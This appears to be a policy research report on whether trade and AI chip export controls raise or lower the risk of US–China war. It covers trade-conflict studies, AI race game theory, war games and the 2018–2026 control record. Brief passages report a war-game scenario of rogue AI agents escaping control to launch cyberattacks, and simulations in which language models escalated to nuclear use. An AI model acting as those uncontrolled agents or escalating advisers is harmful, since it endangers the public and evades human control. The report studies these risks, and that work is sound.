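
There is no good way to check this against great power wars. When Martin and colleagues counted only full wars, trade still had the same two opposite effects, but the evidence that trade between two countries restrains them was weak. The 134 observations of war overstate the evidence, because a war between two coalitions counts once for every pair of opponents in every year it lasts. The United States and China have fought each other in only one war since 1945, in Korea, before China had nuclear weapons.

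AI makes the US–China case even less like those in the data. The most relevant precedent for a technology that might give one country overwhelming power is the American nuclear monopoly, which ended in 1949, a year before the sample begins. A regression estimates how countries behaved on average under the conditions it covers, so it can't show what leaders would do if they believed a rival was about to reach AGI.

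### What a treaty adds to trade

A trade agreement could reduce conflict by increasing trade or in other ways, such as giving governments a place to settle disputes. It could also have no effect on conflict and just be something that countries sign when they are already friendly.

Mansfield and Pevehouse (2000), in *Trade Blocs, Trade Flows, and International Conflict*, studied preferential trading arrangements such as free trade areas, customs unions and common markets, whose members give each other better terms than they give outsiders. In data from after the Second World War, members of the same arrangement were less likely to have military disputes with each other than other pairs of countries were, and the risk fell markedly as they traded more. Between countries that did not share an arrangement, the amount of trade made relatively little difference.

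This fits Copeland's theory quite well, because an agreement gives both countries reason to expect trade to continue. The United States and China are not in any such agreement together. Taken at face value, the finding implies that their large trade does little to keep the peace but would do more under a treaty.

A correlation between trade agreements and peace may be misleading because governments choose their treaty partners. Martin and colleagues found that countries that vote alike at the United Nations had far fewer disputes, even after accounting for trade, distance and alliances. If these countries are also more likely to sign trade agreements, the agreements will appear to prevent more conflict than they do.

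The bias can also lead a study to underestimate what treaties achieve, if it compares rivals that signed one with countries that never had a quarrel. Britain and France signed their commercial treaty of 1860 to defuse tensions, and the founders of European integration wanted to prevent another war between countries that had just fought one. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil helped create the trade bloc Mercosur partly to curb the power of their own armed forces.

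Estimates from Martin and colleagues can be used to roughly separate the effect of a trade agreement from the effect of trade itself. Countries with a preferential agreement traded 55% to 72% more than otherwise similar countries. Given the coefficient of −0.127 for close neighbours, that extra trade would lower the odds of a dispute by about 5% to 7%. In the main regression, which holds trade constant, a free trade area is associated with 18% lower odds, but the 95% range runs from 42% lower to 14% higher. It is therefore unclear whether a treaty affects the odds other than by increasing trade. The number of countries in a pair that belonged to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade or the WTO also made no clear difference.

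Comparing each pair of countries before and after an agreement should remove most of the effect of long-standing friendship. Martin and colleagues made this comparison using two methods. With the first, they estimated that the risk of a dispute was 2.3 percentage points lower with a free trade area, a result barely significant by the loosest conventional standard. With the second, they found almost no change. Neither method rules out the possibility that two governments signed because their relations were already improving.

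The direct effect of treaties on conflict is therefore uncertain, while their effect through trade is small but better supported. According to Philippe Martin's summary of the research in VoxEU's *Make trade not war?*, trade created by regional agreements makes wars between states less likely, but greater overall openness makes them more likely. By that logic, a US trade agreement with China would lower the risk of war between the two countries, while a US agreement with Malaysia would raise it.

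These studies also measure formal agreements that usually last for years, so they do not estimate the effect of a one-year truce like the one agreed in Busan. Such a truce gives companies much less reason to invest in trade between the two countries.

### Chokepoints and the content of trade

All these estimates count a dollar of soybeans the same as a dollar of chips, so they would barely reflect the effect of the American chip controls. If a ban removed 5% of the trade between two neighbours, the coefficient above implies that the odds of a dispute would rise by less than 1%, whatever the banned product was. Sales of Nvidia's chips to China may not even be recorded as trade between the United States and China, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.

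Flores (2020), in *Trade Patterns as a Source of Militarized Conflict*, criticizes research on trade and conflict for looking almost exclusively at the volume of trade. He proposes measures of whether two countries' products complement each other, how easily each could replace the other as a supplier or customer, and how much they compete in other countries' markets. Demir (2023), in *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, similarly argues that researchers have neglected intermediate goods, the parts and materials that companies turn into finished products. By Demir's count, the United States supplied 10% of the trade in vital and hard-to-replace intermediate goods in 2020, down from 14% in 1995, and China supplied 8%.

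Pham and Scholten's argument about supply chains rests on a statistical study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). An earlier conference paper, *Complex Global Value Chains and Economic Interdependence* (2023), introduced the study's main variable, how much traded goods depend on inputs from other countries. Crude oil needs few foreign inputs once a well is working, while an advanced chip needs many. The 2026 study predicts that trade in goods like chips deters escalation far more than ordinary trade does, because a conqueror would capture the factory but not its suppliers.

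To test this, the study examines which international crises escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method between history and statistics. The researcher records which conditions were present in each case and looks for combinations that regularly occur with the outcome. The method can show, for example, that one condition matters only when another is also present, which an ordinary regression often misses. It does not produce an effect size such as "8% lower odds".

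The study concludes that trade through complex supply chains promotes peace on the whole, and that bringing production home can unintentionally make peace less secure. This evidence is useful because escalation is more relevant to the question of war than a count of ship movements. But the study starts with crises that have already happened, so it can't show whether supply chains prevent them. Companies also probably prefer to build complex supply chains in countries on good terms with their own government, so, as with the trade agreements, good relations may explain the peace. The study's case study of semiconductors and Taiwan illustrates how supply chains might deter war, but there are several other possible reasons why Taiwan has not been invaded since its chip industry grew up.

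Pham and Scholten (2026) argue more strongly that a country that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel is far more vulnerable than one that exports $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics. Trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, and Russia found other buyers for its energy with manageable disruption. It also wanted things an army can capture, such as gas and farmland. If TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, they argue, its factories would give China a reason to invade.

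The Russian case supports them less than it seems to, because Russia invaded Ukraine even though it also relied on Western chips and aircraft parts that it could not easily make itself.

Two cases suggest that countries with chokepoints will also be tempted to use them in disputes that begin over something else. Demir describes how China's rare earth exports to Japan seemed to stop for about two months in 2010, after the Japanese coast guard arrested a Chinese national in disputed waters. In 2019, after a South Korean ruling about the Second World War, Japan began requiring licences for chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. These included photoresist, close to 90% of which South Korea bought from Japan. Neither dispute led to war, so Pham and Scholten could still be right about escalation.

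### An estimate for the United States and China

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2008 study, presents a model built specifically for the US and China. It combines a model of world trade, including trade in parts, with a model of negotiation. Two governments in a dispute each report how much they would lose in a war, and the one that reports the larger loss makes a concession to keep the peace. Each therefore has a reason to understate its loss. If both understate it too much, the talks fail and they fight. This is less likely when the two would really lose more.

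One study used trade data from 1995 to 2020 to estimate what the United States and China would each lose in a war. In the mid-1990s China had more to lose, and in the model it makes concessions worth 0.2% of American consumption. The American advantage shrank as the United States came to depend more on Chinese goods, and was gone by 2015. At the same time, the growth in trade made war less likely because the two countries together would lose more from it.

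Mayer and colleagues then raised American tariffs on Chinese goods in the model. The United States became less dependent on China and got better terms in a dispute, but the risk of war rose because both countries had less reason to avoid it. If one ignores the risk of war, the best American tariff in the model is 13%, since a large buyer can push down the prices foreign sellers charge. With the risk of war included, it is 8%. The best tariff returns to 13% only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully is below 60%, because a country that expects to fight anyway gains more from reducing its dependence beforehand.

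Export controls should have a similar effect, since they also leave China with less to lose from a war, but the simulations cover only tariffs. The estimates also depend heavily on assumptions. Mayer and colleagues do not observe how often US–China talks would fail, so they assume how much each government knows about the other. In their main version, the probability of war is very close to zero in most years. The war they model is conventional and hurts both countries in similar ways. The two governments bargain only once, so the model leaves out preventive war, which is the main danger in the theories about AGI.

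## Race models, war games and simulations

No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers have no past cases to count. They have instead built mathematical models of an AI race, asked people to play officials in invented crises, and used language models to play whole governments. In each method, the researchers decide beforehand what the players want and which moves they can make, and these choices often determine the result.

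### Why countries might race or hold back

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) changes the assumptions of the usual argument for racing one at a time. A country races if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI first. The table shows what one of two identical countries gets from each outcome.

| Outcome for one country | Usual argument for racing | If a race is more dangerous | If winning also brings less power | If cooperation also brings gains |
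|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual argument treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although they could have had 3. Making the race more dangerous lowers what both get from it but doesn't change the choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption that the winner would dominate everyone else. A rival that is only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, and it could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If so, racing alone brings no more than mutual restraint, and less once the gains from cooperation are counted,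 so racing is no longer always the better choice.

Even in the last column, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. With these numbers, a government does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will also hold back. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the numbers to be taken seriously. If letting the rival race alone were worth −5 instead of 0, the order would be the same, but the government would need to be more than 75% confident that its rival would hold back. An American official who thinks a Chinese victory in AI would be a disaster would therefore need much more confidence in China's restraint than the table's numbers imply.

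Such reassurance is at least conceivable. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think the US and China were in a race to AGI, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the American think tank CNAS, judged that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but did not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's.

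Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition for when the dilemma disappears. The first country to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the careful one still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

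(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains, before the cost, by accelerating while its rival is careful. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and expect 60 each, although each could expect 70 if both were careful. If c is above 12, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual acceleration is stable too, so each country has to trust the other to choose caution.

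This condition suggests how an economic treaty could slow the race. If a treaty guaranteed the loser access to the winner's AI and raised B from 40 to 70, the gain from accelerating would fall from 12 to 6. A danger of 10 would then be enough to make caution stable. Export controls that shut the loser out would have the opposite effect. But the treaty would face the commitment problem, because the winner would have to keep its promise after it had AGI.

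Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interest. In their model, a country that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They value a safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at −C. Even a country certain to win the race would then have an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative when C is above about 5.7.

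The result therefore depends mainly on how bad leaders think losing control of AI would be. Both countries pause if their leaders think it would be very bad, and both race if they think it would be less bad and the countries are nearly level. In intermediate cases, the country ahead pauses while the one behind races to overtake it, or both would pause if they trusted each other. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But polls of Americans are weak evidence of what Xi Jinping thinks, or even of what an American president thinks.

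Chip controls would have two opposing effects in this model. They would widen the American lead, which moves the countries away from the near-tie in which both race. But they would probably also increase hostility and reduce the share of the benefit that reaches the loser, and both changes raise the value of winning and so the incentive to race.

Root (2026) presents a set of models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND. Cooperation would give the United States and China the most economic growth, but in the first model each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. Hendrycks, Schmidt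 and Wang's proposal relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain both sides, but in Root's first model both carry it out and end up poorer than if they had cooperated.

In all the models, restraint becomes more attractive as the shared danger grows. This is nearly an assumption, since each model includes a harm to both countries. The models are more useful for showing how large that harm must be to make restraint worthwhile, and that even a large one may leave two cautious countries racing because neither trusts the other.

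### How a race could lead to war by accident

Several writers have described how countries racing to develop AI could end up in a war they didn't want. They reason mostly from how the technology works, because armed forces have little experience of fighting each other with advanced AI.

A government that fears falling behind has a reason to use AI for weapons, surveillance and planning before it knows how the systems fail. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reviews the concern that defence planners will follow recommendations from systems that are unreliable in new situations and whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

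Speed makes such errors harder to correct. Autonomous weapons on both sides could respond to each other before any officer understood what was happening, a scenario analysts call a "flash war". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that shorter decision times leave less time for a hotline call. They also worry that small AI-steered drones could do great damage without obviously crossing a red line, and that the other side might eventually use force to stop them.

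Shorter decision times would also make the fear of a disarming strike more dangerous. In a crisis, a government unsure of its rival's AI would have less time to check ambiguous signs of an attack, so it would feel more pressure to strike first.

The first shots need not involve either great power. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the path from a smaller war to a great power war into four factors:

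Risk = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance of de-escalation).

They do not put numbers on these factors, but the formula shows why small changes in crisis management matter. If shorter decision times cut the share of such crises that governments defuse from 99% to 97%, the risk of war would triple. Kempkey and colleagues note that no proxy war became a great power war during the Cold War. They credit this to direct communication, recognised nuclear red lines, hours to decide, and enough distance between the great powers and the forces they backed. AI could reduce the last two in particular.

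AI could also make accidents less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that a well-trained system might give more reliable advice than a tired official, and Kempkey and colleagues accept that new crisis-management tools could limit the danger. Sarah Kreps even argues that developing AGI faster could improve stability. For the next few years, however, the case that AI increases the danger is more convincing, because armed forces can buy a fast system much sooner than they can learn when to distrust it.

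Presidents Biden and Xi took one small step to reduce the risk of nuclear war in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint political statement had no means of verification and left out AI that detects attacks, chooses conventional targets or advises leaders. A president with five minutes to act on an AI system's warning would still make the decision, but could hardly check whether the warning was right. According to CNAS, the two countries' leaders discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

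### Exercises on the arrival of AGI

RAND has run the largest published series of exercises on AGI crises. By October 2025 it had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, a RAND researcher. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as a two-hour session for 10 to 16 people with relevant careers. They usually play the senior members of the US National Security Council, receive news of a crisis in two stages and recommend a response to the president.

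*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the game that comes closest to preventive war. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to obstruct its progress or speed up their own. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. The players were thus divided over the same shared danger that determines the outcome in the race models. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

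In a scenario that Smith and colleagues ran four times, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and the government cannot tell who is responsible. About a week later in the game, it learns that AI agents outside anyone's control caused the attack. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or rogue AI. A government that guessed wrong in the first week could retaliate against a country that the same agents were also attacking.

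These exercises help show what officials would want to know. They are much less useful for judging whether a war would follow, because everyone plays the American side. The designers write China's moves in advance, so no Chinese team can misread an American precaution and react to it.

In one board game about the AI race, opposing teams, typically four, play governments such as the United States and China as well as technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments which thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Burdette and Demelash, by contrast, expected a country to be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. The game's rules may explain the difference, since the game has to end and a team that is losing near the end has little reason to be patient. The game's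 developers also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. If real chip controls worked the same way, they would gain some time but make the relationship between the two countries more dangerous.

### War games over Taiwan

War games about Taiwan usually begin after the decision to fight. The best-known public example is *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), from the American think tank CSIS. Its designers played out a 2026 Chinese invasion 24 times, varying assumptions such as whether Japan let American forces fight from bases on its territory. The invasion failed in most runs, but the United States and its partners lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops. The ships lost in a typical game included two American aircraft carriers.

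Losses on that scale give both governments a strong reason to avoid the war. But the players could not choose peace, so the game does not show how likely an invasion is or whether access to chips could prevent one.

Economic pressure matters more in a blockade than in an invasion. CSIS ran 26 blockade war games for a study it published in July 2025. In those games, Taiwan's main weakness was its reliance on imported energy, and the blockades created pressure to escalate that was hard to contain. Chip factories need constant electricity, so a blockade could halt TSMC's production even without an attack on its plants. This would cut off American AI companies' chip supply more slowly than an invasion, and the damage would be easier to reverse.

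In *Red Kraken*, a newer CSIS game set in the summer of 2027, a Chinese military exercise effectively quarantines Taiwan while China prepares cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States needs to mobilise. Each side has a limited number of tokens to spread across ten targets, including ports, airports and freight railways. Americans from both parties played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The agent probably follows written doctrine more closely than an American player would, but Chinese leaders might not follow it in a crisis.

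The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, went further by including nuclear escalation in its game. In October 2025 it asked 15 officers, academics, congressional staff and think tank experts to play out a war over Taiwan in 2030, starting three weeks after the war began. It concluded that both sides, especially the American-led coalition, would face strong pressure to use nuclear weapons within the region. It also found that such use would not necessarily lead to an all-out nuclear exchange, and that American reluctance to risk escalation ended in conventional defeat.

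One game with 15 people is weak evidence for that last finding, and being wrong about it would be dangerous. The designers set out to introduce nuclear escalation, so its appearance in the game is not evidence of how likely it is. The Heritage Foundation supplemented the exercise with AI simulations and again found that a limited nuclear war could emerge, but it based the simulations on the exercise's findings, so they are not an independent check. Heritage itself calls the conditions for keeping such a war limited "narrow and fragile", which is a good reason not to rely on them.

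### Language models as heads of government

Simulations with language models are much cheaper than games with people, so researchers can repeat them many times. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, all now badly out of date, run eight invented countries. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some got into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

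Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) repeated the idea with stronger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led opposing nuclear powers in 21 games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. Threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the opponent back down. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced their violence, but they never made concessions or withdrew.

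Language models are not more warlike than people in every war game. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) compared a National Security Council made up of people with one made up of AI. The human council mostly used diplomacy to set red lines for China, while the AI council sought high-level talks to reduce tensions. After an attack on an American satellite, the AI council explored legal remedies, but the human council cited international law mainly to justify more aggressive tactics.

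The rules explain part of this disagreement, since Payne's models were in a nuclear crisis and had nuclear options. The wording of the instructions also matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites research in which models changed their decisions when someone reworded the scenario or ran it again. In another study, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The benchmark therefore repeats each scenario with the answers in random order and adds single sentences to otherwise identical scenarios to see what changes. A figure like 95% that has not held up under such tests reflects one set of instructions as much as the models themselves.

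These simulations are better evidence about AI advisers than about Chinese or American leaders, because a language model in a game has nothing to lose, unlike a president who fears death, defeat and losing office. The practical danger is that officials might follow a model's advice in a crisis. Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas studied this in *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* by giving people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities a new AI tool to use in a simulated US–China crisis over Taiwan. Games that combine human players with AI tools are closer to how governments are likely to use AI than games in which models make the decisions alone.

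### Forecasts of war

Expert forecasts can reflect factors that a game leaves out, but they don't show how each expert reached an answer. In a late 2024 survey by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, about 40% of the experts expected a world war within ten years, and about 65% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force in that time.

Those percentages are shares of the people surveyed, so they are compatible with a 55% chance of an attack on Taiwan, if most respondents thought an attack slightly more likely than not, or with a much higher chance. The survey also predates the Busan truce and the renewed sales of American chips to China. An attack on Taiwan becomes a great power war only if the United States fights. For example, if there were a 20% chance of an attack within ten years and a 50% chance that the United States would intervene if that happened, the chance of such a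 war would be 10%. Nobody can estimate the chance of intervention well, because the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight.

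## The record of US and Chinese AI trade restrictions, 2018–2026

Unlike players in a war game, the United States and China have suffered real losses from restricting trade with each other since 2018. If such restrictions tended to lead to military moves, there should be some sign of it after eight years. But neither government chose its dates at random, and elections, tariffs and summits often fell in the same weeks as new chip rules. The timing of the restrictions is some evidence of what each government was reacting to and how fast, but not of what would have happened without them.

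### From single companies to a whole country

The first American measures targeted individual companies, starting with ZTE in 2018. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that can receive American technology only under licence. A year later the department used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. TSMC had made Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019. According to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, by 2022 Huawei was producing a successor in mainland China that was only slightly better. The blacklist probably delayed Huawei's chip business by two or three years but did not destroy it.

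The United States also put a 25% tariff on Chinese semiconductors in 2018 and doubled it in January 2025. The tariff had little effect on AI, because American data centres hardly use Chinese AI chips.

In October 2022 the United States extended its restrictions from individual companies to China as a whole. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the new rules stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips in China. The rules also restricted exports of the machines used to make such chips. The Commerce Department cited the Chinese armed forces' use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the United States was not trying to separate the two economies. An industry expert told the New York Times that such rules would have looked like an act of war five years earlier.

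Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, quotes these statements and, like Pottinger, attributes the shift to the difficulty of telling military buyers from civilian ones. Kot argues that this difficulty grew as Xi Jinping tied private companies more closely to the state and civilian industry more closely to the armed forces, so American officials stopped trying to distinguish the two kinds of buyer and restricted both. The explanation fits the order of events, but Kot warns that it rests on a single case. A simpler motive, the desire to stay ahead, would also fit, since Sullivan said the same autumn that he wanted as large a lead as possible.

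### How a performance threshold works

US export controls on chips use a measure called "total processing performance", or TPP, to determine which chips companies may sell freely. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

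| What the rule measures | The H200 | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, general control on sales to China | 15,800 | 4,800 | Needs a licence |
| TPP, for a case-by-case decision since January 2026 | 15,800 | 21,000 | Passes |
| Memory bandwidth, for the same decision | 4,800 GB/s | 6,500 GB/s | Passes |
| Combined TPP that a data centre provides to Chinese companies, since November 2026 | 15,800 per chip | 12,000,000 | Needs a licence above about 760 chips |

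The limits have changed partly because companies design chips to fit under them. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 chip to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the Biden administration's controls, adds that manufacturers could understate the speed of the links or let buyers adjust it after the sale.

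In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped link speed as a test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* describes, and began to measure performance relative to chip size. Paul Scharre told CNAS (2023) that the aim was to cut China off from leading-edge chips without unduly constraining American companies. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400 but a lot of fast memory. Its TPP is only about 15% of that of Nvidia's earlier H100, so ITIF's description of the two chips as comparable is true only of memory, which matters most when a company runs a finished model.

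A limit on each chip also doesn't restrict the number of chips. CSIS concludes that the drafters of the 2022 rule underestimated how far Chinese companies could get by linking large numbers of weaker chips. The 2026 limit on data centres addresses this for rented chips by counting the total that a centre, or a group of linked centres, provides to Chinese customers.

### Measures and countermeasures

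| American step | Chinese step that followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019: puts Huawei on the Entity List | Announces its own blacklist of foreign firms | 2 weeks |
| October 2022: restricts AI chips and chipmaking machines | Bars the US firm Micron's chips from key infrastructure | 7 months |
| October 2023: tightens the thresholds | Requires licences for graphite | 3 days |
| December 2024: restricts HBM and more machines | Bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 1 day |
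| April 2025: announces worldwide tariffs | Requires licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| September 2025: extends the Entity List to affiliates | Extends rare earth licensing to more metals and to foreign-made goods | 10 days |
| January 2026: allows some H200 sales | Limits purchases of the H200 | Within 3 months |
| November 2026: restricts rented compute | Protests but holds back retaliation | 1 day |

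China's responses became much faster after 2022, when it had a new export control law but had hardly used it against the United States. By December 2024 it could respond to US chip controls in a day with a ban on mineral exports. Officials cannot draft such a ban overnight, so they must have had it ready, which suggests that the quick responses were retaliation rather than coincidence. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) also treats the 2024 ban as a response to the chip controls.

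China's responses also came to resemble the American measures. Its 2023 graphite licensing rules applied to buyers in every country, while its 2024 export ban named the United States. Its October 2025 rare earth rules covered goods that foreign companies make outside China, as the US Foreign Direct Product Rule does for chips. Each government can therefore cite the other's rules as a precedent for its own.

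But China did not retaliate against every American measure. It imposed no mineral restrictions in response to two large ones in the first half of 2025, a worldwide licensing system for chips and a ban on the H20. Its rare earth licences of April 2025 were a response to tariffs. The table leaves out American measures that China did not retaliate against, so on its own it makes the exchange look more automatic than it has been.

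### The controls of December 2024 and January 2025

The Biden administration's last two packages were its broadest. On 2 December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to Axios' *Commerce Department hits China with sweeping export controls* (2024). American toolmakers had been supplying China from factories in other countries, so new rules also covered foreign-made machines that contained controlled American circuits. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* counts 140 additions to the Entity List, including Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean organisations. The administration exempted Japan and the Netherlands as a reward for adopting similar controls.

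China responded the next day with restrictions that extended beyond commercial buyers. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) notes that China barred exports of dual-use minerals to any American military user.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. About 120 countries, including India, Israel and Singapore, could buy only a limited number of advanced chips. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. American chipmakers and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It didn't formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*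 (2026). The United States had no replacement for the rule during those 18 months, and billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to overseas data centres that Chinese AI companies used, as AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports.

### Reversals over the H20 and H200

The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them again in return for 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from selling certain AI chips there. Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue* puts Nvidia's earlier H20 sales to China at more than $7 billion in one quarter, so the government's share could have been about $1 billion a quarter. Critics reasonably argued that the payment undermined the security argument for the controls.

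By then the Chinese government had raised its own security concerns about the H20, and it soon banned purchases of the chip, within six months of the US government blocking sales.

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department tried to close a gap that often let companies on the Entity List keep buying through unlisted subsidiaries. Its new affiliates rule automatically covered any firm at least half owned by listed companies, which added thousands of firms at once. China issued its rare earth rules ten days later, and the United States then agreed in the Busan truce to suspend the affiliates rule for a year. This is the clearest case of Chinese retaliation leading the United States to back down on an export control.

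In January 2026 the administration turned its promise to allow H200 sales to China into a formal rule (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Exporters who meet these conditions get a case-by-case review, which does not guarantee a licence.

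The government also collects a 25% tariff on these chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the testing requirement brings them into the United States before they go to China, so the government can tax them as imports. The tariff works as a tax on exports to China and, unlike an ordinary tariff, protects no American producer. President Trump described the arrangement as the United States getting 25% "in terms of the dollar value". In *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, Esposito and Sergi (2026) take this remark as a sign of how transactional the policy had become.

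Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, but Esposito and Sergi write that China's government planned to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances.

### The controls on models and rented compute

In June 2026 the United States applied an export control to AI models themselves. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone and restored them at the start of July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) links the order to the models' reported ability to find serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, and points out that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without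 warning.

The order may have changed what every other country expects, even though it was not aimed at China in particular. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to protect themselves through guaranteed access and openly available models, many of which are now Chinese. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States had used a chokepoint and given its allies a reason to look for a way around it.

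On 16 November 2026 the administration restricted rented compute. Until then, a Chinese company could legally use American chips located in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the Chinese company iFlytek had worked around the first controls by renting Nvidia A100s through third parties. According to the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026), the new rule brings protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

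*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) summarises the rule's two main parts. Suppliers need a licence to equip any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the second requirement if they report monthly. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licensing rules.

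American politics strongly influenced the timing of the rule. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Nvidia was in a scandal over its links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of passing chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all export controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department normally writes such rules. The rule reflected a dispute between American agencies rather than a calculated attempt to provoke China.

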